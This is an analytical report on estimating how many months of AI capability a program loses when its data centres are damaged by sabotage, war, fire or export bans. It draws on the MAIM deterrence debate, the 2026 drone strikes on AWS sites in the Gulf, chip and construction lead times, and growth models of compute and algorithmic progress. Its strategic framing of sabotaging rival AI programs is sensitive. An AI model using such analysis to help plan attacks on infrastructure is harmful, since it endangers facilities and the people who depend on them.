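# Converting Physical Damage into Months of Delay in Frontier AI Capability

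## What does a delay of some months mean for an AI program?

A capability delay is the extra time an AI developer needs to reach a given level of AI capability after losing some of its equipment. Estimates of such delays matter mostly in arguments about sabotage and war, where the question is how many months of progress a country would lose if another country damaged the data centres in which it trains its most capable models. The same calculation applies to a fire, a failed power supply or a blocked shipment of chips. Delays are hard to estimate, partly because the loss is measured in chips and buildings and has to be converted into time, and partly because writers use "months of delay" to mean several different things.

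*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) shaped the current debate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state that built it alone would either dominate its rivals or lose control of the system, and that the rivals, who could accept neither outcome, would disable the project before it was complete. They expect that a state that foresaw this would not make the attempt. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and hold that it already exists because of the "relative ease" of spying on and sabotaging a rival's AI project.

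They arrange the possible actions as a ladder of escalation. Espionage is at the bottom, followed by covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally broader hostilities, including threats against assets unrelated to AI. They call the physical attacks "likely unnecessary" and advise states to improve their cyber capabilities to avoid them.

Hendrycks and colleagues order the rungs by how provocative they are but do not say how long a setback each would cause. They write that the net effect of MAIM may be a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, but they do not say for how long. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives rough durations. It says that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware "for months or years", and that MAIM should forestall superintelligence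 "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify. Neither text contains a worked estimate.

The argument for deterrence by sabotage needs an estimate of how long each attack delays the rival. A state that wants to hold a rival back by three years needs three successful attacks if each causes a year's delay, but eighteen if each causes two months', and the rival's government will have had time to prepare for most of the eighteen. The claim that physical attacks are unnecessary also depends on the size of the delay, since it holds only if less escalatory sabotage sets the rival back enough. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, counts the strategy as carried out only if attacks delay AI development in the target country by at least six months, which leaves open what the six months measure.

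### What a program consists of, and what its compute does

A frontier AI program builds models that are among the most capable of their time. Its physical parts are chips, the buildings that house, cool and connect them, and electricity. The chips' processing capacity is called compute, and it is often measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.2 million), drawing about 1.9 gigawatts. The program also needs staff, the methods they have developed (algorithms, code and knowledge of what fails), training data, and the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run it.

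Destroying a site removes chips, a building and a power connection, but the program keeps its methods and, if nobody is hurt, its staff. Data and weights survive wherever someone has kept a copy, and copies are easy to store. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about three terabytes, which fits on a single disk. So a program that has lost a third of its chips can still run every model it had the day before, though it can run fewer copies of each at once. It keeps its best capability, but its further progress slows.

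An AI program and the data center it uses can also have different owners. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Damage to one site may therefore reduce the capacity of several developers, and how much each loses depends on its contracts.

How a loss of chips affects progress depends on what the chips were being used for. A final training run is the long computation that produces a model for release. Epoch AI estimates that the run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 90 to 165 days on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips. Experiments are runs that test ideas before researchers commit to a final one. They use a lot of compute, since a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and Epoch AI notes that testing whether a method scales is often compute-intensive. Inference means running finished models,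 for customers or for the developer's own research.

Final runs are the smallest of these uses. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. The figures come from investor documents in which the last quarter was still a projection. Only about half a billion of the $5 billion went to the final runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found the same pattern at two Chinese developers that published their accounts on going public. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. Their share of the operations performed is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because chips stand idle more often between experiments than during a final run. Epoch AI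 estimates that by 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development and inference.

The loss of a third of a program's compute is therefore a poor guide to when its next model will appear. Managers can turn customers away, which reduces revenue immediately but leaves research unaffected. They can cut experiments, in which case the next model may come out on time while the methods meant for the one after it arrive late. If the lost building held the next model's final training run, that model is delayed directly.

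### Four quantities, all in months

The outage is how long a facility is out of service. An engineer could estimate it without knowing anything about AI.

Stock recovery is the time until the program replaces the compute it lacks, from any source. Recovery can mean regaining the compute it had on the day of the damage or catching up with the level it had planned, and the two times differ widely when a fleet is growing fast. A program may regain its earlier level within weeks because new chips keep arriving at its other sites, but remain below its planned level for a long time.

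Capability delay is how much later the program reaches a milestone than it would have without the damage, where a milestone is a fixed level of capability or compute. Nobody can observe how the program would have progressed without the damage, so an estimate of the delay is only as good as the forecast of that progress.

The lead is the time between one program reaching a milestone and its rival reaching it. Damage may change the lead by more or less than it delays capability. Even without damage, the lead varies over time and with the method of measurement. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. For July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates a lead of 4.4 to 5.3 months, measured back to when American models reached Kimi K3's level. It also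 estimates that the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories will take about 8.6 and 8.8 months to match the best American model in its comparison. Delaney holds that countries' security depends on the gap in capabilities between them, which would make the lead the most relevant figure.

Capability delay is easiest to see on a graph with time on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. One line shows the program as it would have gone undamaged. A second line follows the first until the day of the damage, then climbs more slowly, either temporarily or permanently. A horizontal line at the height of a chosen milestone crosses the undamaged line first and the damaged line later, and the distance between the two crossings is the capability delay. The vertical distance between the lines on a given day shows how much weaker the program's best model is than it would have been without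 the damage.

Delay is the horizontal distance between the planned and damaged capability lines at a given milestone. One event can therefore cause different delays at different milestones, depending on the shape of the damaged line. One measure of capability is the time horizon from the testing organisation METR, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Suppose the time horizon doubles every *d* months. If the damaged program returns to its old growth rate but stays below its planned level by a factor of *k*, the two lines run parallel on a logarithmic scale, and the delay is *d* × log₂(*k*) months at every later milestone. If the damage permanently lengthens the doubling time from *d* to *d′*, the lines diverge, and a milestone *N* doublings ahead arrives *N* × (*d′* − *d*) months late.

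Slower growth delays distant milestones much more than a one-time loss of capability does. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found a doubling time of about seven months, estimates both effects on the arrival of AI that can do one-month tasks. Halving the time horizon delays it by 0.6 years, and doubling the doubling time delays it by a further 4.8 years. The formulas give nearly the same results. One lost doubling adds seven months, and eight doublings at fourteen months each instead of seven add 56 months. The trend has since sped up, which shortens the delay from a given proportional loss. With a doubling time of about four months, the figure in the blog post on Chinese models, the same halving would cause a delay of four months.

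*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the delay from a compute slowdown that involves no physical damage. It compares OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, with a continuation of the earlier trend. Under the slowdown, AI systems are projected to complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than they otherwise would. The delay is longer for the harder milestone because the program reaches it later, after more time in the slow period. The size of these delays depends on the contestable assumption that compute, rather than researchers' labour, limits the improvement of methods. Even without that assumption, any lasting fall in the rate of growth would delay harder milestones more.

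### One outage, several delays

A hypothetical program, Alder, shows how much the four quantities can differ. On 1 January it has a million H100-equivalents, half of them used for research and development, and its fleet doubles every six months, the pace Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. That day a fire closes a building that holds 300,000 of its H100-equivalents. The building reopens at full capacity on 1 July, so the outage lasts six months.

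Deliveries to Alder's other sites continue, and at this rate of growth they bring 300,000 chips in about ten weeks, so Alder has a million again by the middle of March. Its fleet stays smaller than planned until the building reopens, but the gap shrinks as a share of the planned fleet, from 30% on the day of the fire to 15% on the eve of the reopening, when Alder runs 1.7 million chips instead of two million.

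Suppose first that the building ran both experiments and customer services, and that Alder's next milestone depends only on its accumulated research compute. If the loss is split equally between research and customers, research is short of 150,000 chips for six months, or 900,000 chip-months. If the milestone was due on 1 July, when Alder would have a million chips on research, making up the deficit would take about 26 days. If it was due at the end of the year, when Alder would have two million, it would take about 13 days. The six-month outage therefore delays the milestone by two to four weeks. The delay is shorter for the later milestone, whereas Whitfill and colleagues found the opposite for a lasting slowdown. This estimate treats all chip-months of research as interchangeable, so the delay would be longer if some experiments had to wait for the results of others. Alder could shorten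 the delay by moving chips from customers to research.

Now suppose the building held a five-month final training run with one month left, and no other site will have enough interconnected chips to take it over until July. The model was due on 1 February. If Alder's engineers saved a copy of the unfinished weights elsewhere, they resume on 1 July and finish on 1 August, six months late. If the only copy burned, they start again on 1 July and finish on 1 December. The capability delay is then ten months, although the outage still lasts six months and the stock of chips recovers exactly as before.

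Alder's rival, Birch, was seven months behind and due to match Alder's new model on 1 September. If the copy survived, Alder's lead falls to one month. If it burned, Birch gets there three months before Alder. Both results assume that Birch's date is fixed, but it may move. The lead shrinks by Alder's delay minus Birch's, so if a failure at a shared chip supplier had delayed both by ten months, the lead would still be seven months. Birch may also slip because Alder has. Denain and Wu point out that a follower can learn from publications, rumours, a frontier model's behaviour and the data that model generates, which should spare it many costly experiments. While Alder's model is missing, Birch has less to learn from, so Alder loses less of its lead than its own delay would suggest.

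## How long does lost computing capacity take to replace?

The six-month outage at Alder's building was an assumption of the example. The length of a real outage depends on the damage, whether repair crews can work safely, and how soon suppliers deliver chips, transformers and cooling equipment. How quickly the whole program regains its compute depends mainly on how fast it was growing.

### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

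There is one case on record of war damage to large commercial data centers. Starting on 1 March 2026, Iran retaliated for American and Israeli attacks with drone strikes that hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone damaged an AWS facility in Bahrain when it landed nearby. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power delivery and water damage from putting out the fires, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026). Cooling systems also failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

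AWS groups its data centers into 39 geographic regions (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). Each region has at least three availability zones, which are separate clusters of buildings within 100 kilometres of each other, so that others can take over when one fails. The first strikes impaired two of the three zones in the UAE. In Bahrain, AWS lost one zone in March and a second in April, and the company later said this was more than its services were designed to withstand.

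AWS's estimates of the repair time grew from hours to months. It first said it would restore connections to the damaged UAE zone in "several hours", and later that it expected recovery to take "at least a day", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. By the evening of 2 March it expected a "prolonged" recovery. Later that month drones disrupted the Bahrain region again, CRN's *AWS Data Center ‘Disrupted’ By Drones In Middle East* reported. On 30 April AWS said restoring normal operations would take several months. It had stopped billing customers in the two regions, and its status page listed 31 services as disrupted, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026).

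On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore access to the Bahrain region or to one of the three UAE zones. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), which carried the Reuters report, adds that the company was replacing equipment in the UAE and promised updates on that work "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027. AWS gave no completion date for either region. The services were still out in late October, nearly eight months after a notice that gave a timescale of hours.

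The estimates lengthened partly because the damage increased. Drones returned to Bahrain twice after the first attack, and AWS could not safely begin long repairs while the war might resume. Tom's Hardware also expected a chip shortage to slow the work. The case is therefore weak evidence of how long the same repairs would take in peacetime. But it does show that an operator's first estimate, made while the fire brigade still controls the building, is a poor basis for a forecast.

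Most customers recovered long before the buildings were repaired. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM reported that within days the transport company Careem, the delivery company Talabat and several financial services were running again from AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. The newsletter had also moved its website, and its staff restored the missing data by hand from local copies. The app of one large bank, ADCB, was still down at the time. In Bahrain, most customers had already left on AWS's advice when the second zone failed in April.

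The customers who lost the most had stored their only copy of their data in Bahrain or in the worst-hit UAE zone. AWS could not recover that data, and Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, describes the loss as permanent. Some customers had a legal reason for keeping everything in one country. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that data residency rules can force a company to choose between risking a missile strike and risking a fine. An AI developer whose model weights fall under such rules would face the same choice.

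The capacity Amazon lost was small compared with what it was adding. Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026) reports that AWS added about $147 billion of property and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, up from about $65 billion in the same months of 2025. That is about $540 million a day in 2026. If the damaged equipment had cost $5 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, AWS would have added that much in nine or ten days. The outage in Bahrain will last at least until 2027, but Amazon's total stock of equipment may have recovered within weeks.

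The case is much weaker evidence about frontier AI. Press coverage describes the sites as general cloud facilities that served banks, public bodies and ordinary businesses, and does not mention frontier training there. A bank can move its software to another region because the software needs few machines and spare ones are available. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of connected chips, and few owners keep that many idle. No single customer lost most of its compute, so the strikes provide no evidence of how a frontier AI program would cope with a loss that large.

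### Lead times from chips to chip plants

Developers can replace lost compute by renting chips, buying them, or building the data centers, power plants and chip factories that more chips require, and each step takes longer than the one before. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated each step's lead time, roughly the time from planning an expansion to using it, and matched it to the scale of investment at which that step becomes the main constraint.

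| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | close to zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip plant | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
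| Building a new advanced chip plant | about $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The near-zero figure for renting holds only for small amounts. Cloud companies let customers reserve hundreds or a few thousand chips at a few days' notice, which is enough for many experiments. A program that has lost hundreds of thousands of chips, or that hopes to rent them abroad, has to find an owner with that much idle capacity. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Justin Copie, who runs a company that sells AWS services, as saying in September 2026 that people do not realise "how scarce the compute capacity" is.

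Buying chips takes about half a year in normal times, but supply has been tight in 2026. Amazon raised its spending plan for the year because of limits on the supply of memory chips, according to Asianet Newsable's investor-news item *AMZN Stock Drops 7% As AI Spending Soars Past Expectations*. If the extra money covers higher prices, some of the growth in AI spending has bought no extra compute. A damaged program would be ordering replacements in this market, behind customers who had ordered earlier.

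Chips are useless without a building that has power and cooling, and the time needed to provide one varies most. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that going from project approval to running chips typically takes 22 months in the UAE (before allowing for the war), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. These estimates exclude finding land and getting the first permits. Some projects have been faster. The first phase of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running in 13 months, and the AI company xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, which Epoch AI calls astonishing.

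Much of the difference between countries comes from electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that a grid connection can take five years or more in parts of Britain, so some developers build their own power supply on site. Epoch AI notes that the largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build. A damaged site whose grid connection survives could skip this wait, and if the building survives too, the main delay is chip delivery. Rebuilding should therefore usually take less time than building a new site, provided the damaged site is safe to work on.

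Construction in 2026 has been running late even without damage. The satellite-analysis firm SynMax told the Financial Times in April that nearly 40% of the American data centers due that year were at risk of missing their dates, with large projects likely to slip by three months or more. in.gr's *Οι καθυστερήσεις στα data centers μπλοκάρουν την επέκταση της AI*, a Greek account of the newspaper's findings, lists slow permits and shortages of workers, electricity, gas turbines and transformers as causes. SynMax also found that builders had not started construction on more than 60% of the projects planned for 2027. OpenAI and Oracle, whose projects were among those in question, said their sites were on schedule.

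These shortages mean that repairs compete with expansion. Doug O'Laughlin, president of the research company SemiAnalysis, told the Financial Times that OpenAI is in effect competing with itself, because workers move between its projects in search of better pay. A program that rebuilt a damaged site would take some of the electricians and transformers from its unfinished sites. It could restore the building and still have no more total compute than if it had not rebuilt. The simplest assumption for an estimate is therefore that the program never replaces the lost compute and makes only its planned additions.

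### How growth shortens the delay

Take today's stock of compute as 1 and suppose that it grows by a factor of *g* each year, so that the plan for *t* years from now is a stock of *g^t*. Now the program loses a fraction *f* of today's stock, but every planned addition still arrives on time. From then on its stock is always smaller than planned by the same amount, *f*. The level planned for year *t* arrives *d* years late, at the moment when the planned stock has grown large enough to cover both that level and the loss:

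*g^(t+d)* = *g^t* + *f*

Solving for the delay gives *d* = ln(1 + *f*/*g^t*) / ln *g*.

If a program's computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and it loses 90% of its chips, it takes about eight months to return to its pre-damage level. It reaches the level planned for one year after the damage about four months late, and the level planned for two years after about two months late. As in Alder's case, the missing chips shrink as a share of the planned stock, from 90% at the time of the damage to 36% a year later and 14% a year after that.

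Current estimates of *g* differ. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute stock grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year in 2025, based on spending that rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to about $13 billion in mid-2025. Its count of H100-equivalents doubled every six months in 2024 and 2025, which implies a factor of four a year. The second figure is higher partly because each generation of chips does more work per dollar, so compute grows faster than spending. Figures for 2026 are scarcer. Additions to AWS's property and equipment rose by a factor of 2.3 in a year, and when a stock grows exponentially, its yearly additions grow by the same factor as the stock. This agrees with the spending-based estimate, although it covers only one cloud company and includes equipment unrelated to AI.

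The table gives the delay in months after a loss of 90%.

| Growth per year | Today's level | Next year's level | Level planned for the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 19.0 | 13.9 | 10.0 |
| 2.2 times | 9.8 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 2.5 times | 8.4 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 times | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Across the two estimates for OpenAI, the delay in reaching next year's level ranges from under two months to just over five. The delay is short for a loss of nine tenths of all chips because the program was about to outgrow its old stock anyway. Slower growth would lengthen it. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because it estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. It would expect a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 on past trends, but around 2035 with longer lead times. If growth fell to 1.5 times a year, a rate included in the table to illustrate a marked slowdown,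 the same loss would delay next year's level by more than a year.

All these figures are delays in compute, and the delay in capability can be longer or shorter.

### Lost stock and lost production

An export ban could stop all deliveries for a year without destroying any chips. If the old schedule then resumes where it stopped, the stock stays at 1 for that year and then grows as before, so after *t* years it is *g^(t−1)*. Every later milestone slips by exactly 12 months, whatever the growth rate. At a growth rate of 2.5, a program that lost 90% of its chips but kept its deliveries would reach next year's level only a third as late.

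A pause delays every milestone by its full length only if the capacity to make chips and data centers also stops growing. Suppliers might instead keep expanding their factories during the ban, then deliver what they had originally planned for the second year. The program would then be missing only the first year's additions, which at this growth rate equal 1.5 times today's stock. With *f* = 1.5 in the formula, the program reaches next year's planned level about six months late and the following year's about three months late.

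Lasting damage to production causes a delay that grows at first and then persists, unlike the delay from a one-off loss of stock, which fades. If chip deliveries fall to half of what the program had planned and stay at half the planned level, still growing at the old rate of 2.5 times a year, the program reaches the capacity planned for next year about six months late and the capacity planned for the following year about eight months late. The delay then levels off at about nine months.

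If a program's compute grows 2.5 times a year, 60% of it comes from chips installed in the previous 12 months. The amount it will own in two years therefore depends much more on what factories make between now and then than on what it owns today.

A chip plant takes longer to rebuild than a data center. Even a major upgrade of an existing plant takes about two years, since the machines that print the circuits take 12 to 18 months to arrive and engineers then need time to install them and reduce the number of faulty chips. Epoch AI's figure of four to five years for a new plant includes permits and other preparation as well as construction, which takes about three years for recent American projects. Losing a plant would therefore reduce chip deliveries for years, usually to several rival developers at once.

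### Whether planned additions would continue

The short delays in the table depend on planned additions continuing, and a badly damaged program might struggle to keep them up. It pays for new chips partly with revenue from customers it can no longer serve, and partly with loans and investment that depend on its prospects. In the worst case, its purchases would shrink in proportion to its remaining capacity. A program left with a tenth of its chips would still grow 2.5-fold a year, but from a tenth of its old size, so it would reach every milestone 30 months late. A 90% loss would therefore delay next year's planned capacity by four months if additions continued as planned, and by 30 months if they shrank in proportion to the remaining chips.

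EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found in October that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued. OpenAI's partners in the UAE still expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts of the Stargate campus before the end of the year. Some projects were late, but consultants blamed worldwide demand for equipment and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. This partial evidence suggests that war delays projects that companies have already paid for but does not stop them.

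New commitments look less secure. Tahir Gok, a consultant on digital infrastructure in the Middle East, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about investing further in the region. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. They modelled a short war that delays construction in the UAE by six months and a long one that delays it by a year, with higher building and insurance costs in both. A UAE data center earns 1.7% less than an American one in the short war and 7.8% less in the long war, when the UAE falls from first to sixth among the ten countries they compare.

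These numbers suggest that an estimate can assume planned additions will continue for a year or two after the damage, but that this assumption weakens later. Additions due soon rest on contracts already signed, while those due in the third year need new decisions from boards and lenders who have seen the damage. If a company cancels a building in Abu Dhabi and puts up the same one in Texas, it loses some time but no compute, while the UAE loses the building. An estimate for a country should therefore assume that fewer additions continue than an estimate for a company does.

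Amazon's spending did not fall after the strikes. In July it expected to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, and it repeated that figure in October. But Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* reported that its free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and investment, was minus $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September. On 1 December it priced $13 billion of convertible notes, a form of debt that lenders can exchange for shares. Amazon can borrow on this scale because its other businesses are large and the damage was small. A specialised AI developer that had lost most of its compute would be seeking loans just after its revenue had collapsed.

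A government would probably step in to help a program it considered vital to national security. Public money could cover loans and insurance that private firms refused, and a government can also help without spending money. In July 2026, for example, the United States allowed G42, the Emirati company building the Stargate campus, to obtain advanced AI chips without export licences. It is uncertain how much faster recovery would be with public money. Epoch AI thinks heavy upfront spending, of the kind people imagine for an "AI Manhattan Project", could shorten lead times, but says there is little evidence on how much time it would save.

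## How does lost compute become lost capability?

Developers make models more capable by using more compute and by finding methods that need less compute for the same result. The delays calculated so far are based only on compute. A program that has lost its chips can keep improving its methods, so it can reach a given capability with fewer chips than it had planned to use. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If a model's capability depends only on its effective compute, the capability delay is the time the program's effective compute takes to grow to the planned level.

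### The logarithmic conversion

Suppose a program's effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year and, after the damage, stays *k* times smaller than planned. The delay in years is then

*d* = ln *k* / ln *G*

*G* is the yearly growth in physical compute multiplied by the yearly gain from methods. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, *G* is 15. Losing half the compute makes *k* equal to 2 and the delay 0.26 years, or about three months. Losing nine tenths makes *k* equal to 10 and the delay about ten months. Each further halving adds another three months but removes fewer chips than the one before, so the delay per chip lost grows as fewer chips remain.

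These two growth rates are still close to current estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The LessWrong post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the growth from better methods, all roughly three- to fourfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues calculate about 3.5, with an interval of 2 to 37. With fivefold growth in compute and 3.5-fold growth from methods, losing half the compute delays progress by 2.9 months, and losing nine tenths delays it by 9.7.

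The table gives the delay in months under several pairs of rates.

| Growth in compute per year | Gain from methods per year | Half the compute lost | Nine tenths lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 4.1 | 13.7 |
| 4 times | 3 times | 3.3 | 11.1 |
| 5 times | 3 times | 3.1 | 10.2 |
| 5 times | 3.5 times | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| 6 times | 4 times | 2.6 | 8.7 |
| 5 times | 16 times | 1.9 | 6.3 |

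The last row uses a much faster rate of improvement in methods. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk research group, found that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. This rate suits a damaged program trying to reach a level that others have already reached. The slower rates fit better if the program was in the lead when the damage happened, because it has nobody to follow.

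Faster progress shortens the delay in months, but a program with half its planned effective compute is still one doubling behind. A rival also gains more in each month of the delay.

The first row matters because the fivefold rate may not last. Epoch AI attributes it to more chips per run, longer runs and better chips, and a developer cannot keep lengthening its runs. The capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by only 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that the leading developers have grown faster than the total supply of chips by taking a larger share of it, and that within a few years their growth could depend more directly on chip production. The same loss would then cause a delay about a third longer than at the fivefold rate.

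The conversion also assumes that *k* stays constant, but *k* falls if planned deliveries continue. The program that loses 90% of its chips while its planned compute grows 2.5 times a year has 1.6 times its original stock a year later, instead of 2.5 times, so *k* has fallen from 10 to about 1.6. If methods keep improving threefold a year, the program reaches the capability planned for that date just over two months late. Counting compute alone, the delay was four months. Using the day-one *k* of 10 in the formula would give nearly 14 months, which is correct only if the program never makes up any of the gap.

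### When lost compute also slows research

The logarithmic conversion assumes that methods go on improving at the old pace after the damage. But most research compute goes into experiments, and a program with fewer chips runs fewer of them. Whitfill and colleagues connect the two in the model behind their forecast, which has two equations. The first relates capability to effective compute:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

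*Y* is the time horizon at 50% reliability, *C* is the compute used for training, *A* is the multiplier from better methods, and *F* is a smooth function whose shape the model leaves open. The second equation, which they take from the economics of research, describes how methods improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

*E* is experiment compute. The exponent *λ* sets how strongly extra experiments speed up research, and *β* sets how much harder improvements become to find as methods get better. Both are positive.

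Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that methods improve at a rate proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. Suppose experiment compute grows at a steady exponential rate. If *E*^*λ* grows faster than *A*^*β*, the growth rate of *A* rises until the two terms grow at the same rate, and if *E*^*λ* grows more slowly, the growth rate of *A* falls until they do. In this steady state, the growth rate of methods is *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that at recent growth rates half of the adjustment takes a matter of months, so they ignore the transition.

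The first equation implies that the time horizon grows at a rate of *s* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*), where *s* is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, substituting the steady state gives

growth of *Y* = *s* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of research compute

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving one doubles the time each doubling takes. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute have both grown at roughly constant exponential rates since 2018 or 2019. If those rates are constant, *s* must be constant too, which means that *F* is a power law. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to that of research compute, so if compute growth halves, time horizon growth does too. With the values that Whitfill and colleagues use, 0.454 for *s* and 0.95 for *λ*/*β*, 1% more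 research compute eventually lengthens the time horizon by about 0.9%.

The causal claim comes from the equations. The two steady exponential trends would look the same if something else had driven both, or if staff numbers, which also grew exponentially, had caused much of the progress.

Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to a gradual slowdown, but the equations also cover a sudden loss. Suppose a program loses half of its research compute and stays at half its planned level from then on. At first its methods are as good as planned, and the delay is close to the three months given by the logarithmic conversion. With fewer experiments, its methods then fall behind until they are where they would have been one compute doubling earlier. The delay settles at the doubling time of compute, which is 5.2 months at fivefold annual growth. For a tenfold loss, the delay grows from ten months to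 17. If *λ* is 1, half of this adjustment takes about five months.

The simple conversion therefore underestimates the delay from a lasting loss by about 40% at these rates. It is more accurate for a program that regains its planned level of compute within a few weeks or months, because its methods have little time to fall behind.

### The evidence for the model

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model, the assumption that *F* is a power law. If it is, a plot of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic axes for models built with the same methods. They chose two families whose models differ in size but share their methods, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For the Llama models, they measured the horizon directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually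 does.

Whitfill and colleagues then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The fit had an R² of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit. The largest models did worse than the slope predicted, possibly because Meta trained its 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter models on the same amount of text, which is too little for the largest. The researchers therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that would have reached the same training loss, a measure of prediction error, if its developer had balanced model size and data well. This raised R² to 0.949.

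The relationship holds over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive, because it rests on only two families and some flattening remains. It also provides no evidence about the second equation, because all models in a family share the same *A*. Comparing them cannot show how *A* responds to lost experiments, and whether the delay is three months or five depends on that response. The value of 0.95 for *λ*/*β* comes from earlier work on OpenAI.

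### Why slower growth costs more than a one-time loss

If compute growth slows from fivefold to about 2.2-fold a year, its logarithmic rate halves, and under the model each year of planned progress takes two years. A milestone planned for three years ahead therefore arrives three years late. A permanent loss of half the compute, by contrast, delays every distant milestone by 5.2 months. The slowdown causes a longer delay than that loss for any milestone planned more than 5.2 months ahead, and a longer delay than losing nine tenths of the compute for any milestone planned more than 17 months ahead.

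This is why Whitfill and colleagues project such long delays, of four years for one-month tasks at 50% reliability and seven years at 80%. They multiply OpenAI's projected compute growth up to 2030 by the past ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth, and hold growth at its 2029–2030 rate after that.

Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative. They assume that only compute limits research, which rules out a software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own methods ever faster without more chips. If such a loop began, the projections would stop applying. The model also leaves out the time developers need to turn new compute into finished AI models.

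Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues let *s* fall as compute rises, which fits their data slightly better, the delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven. They regard their main results as a lower bound if returns are diminishing.

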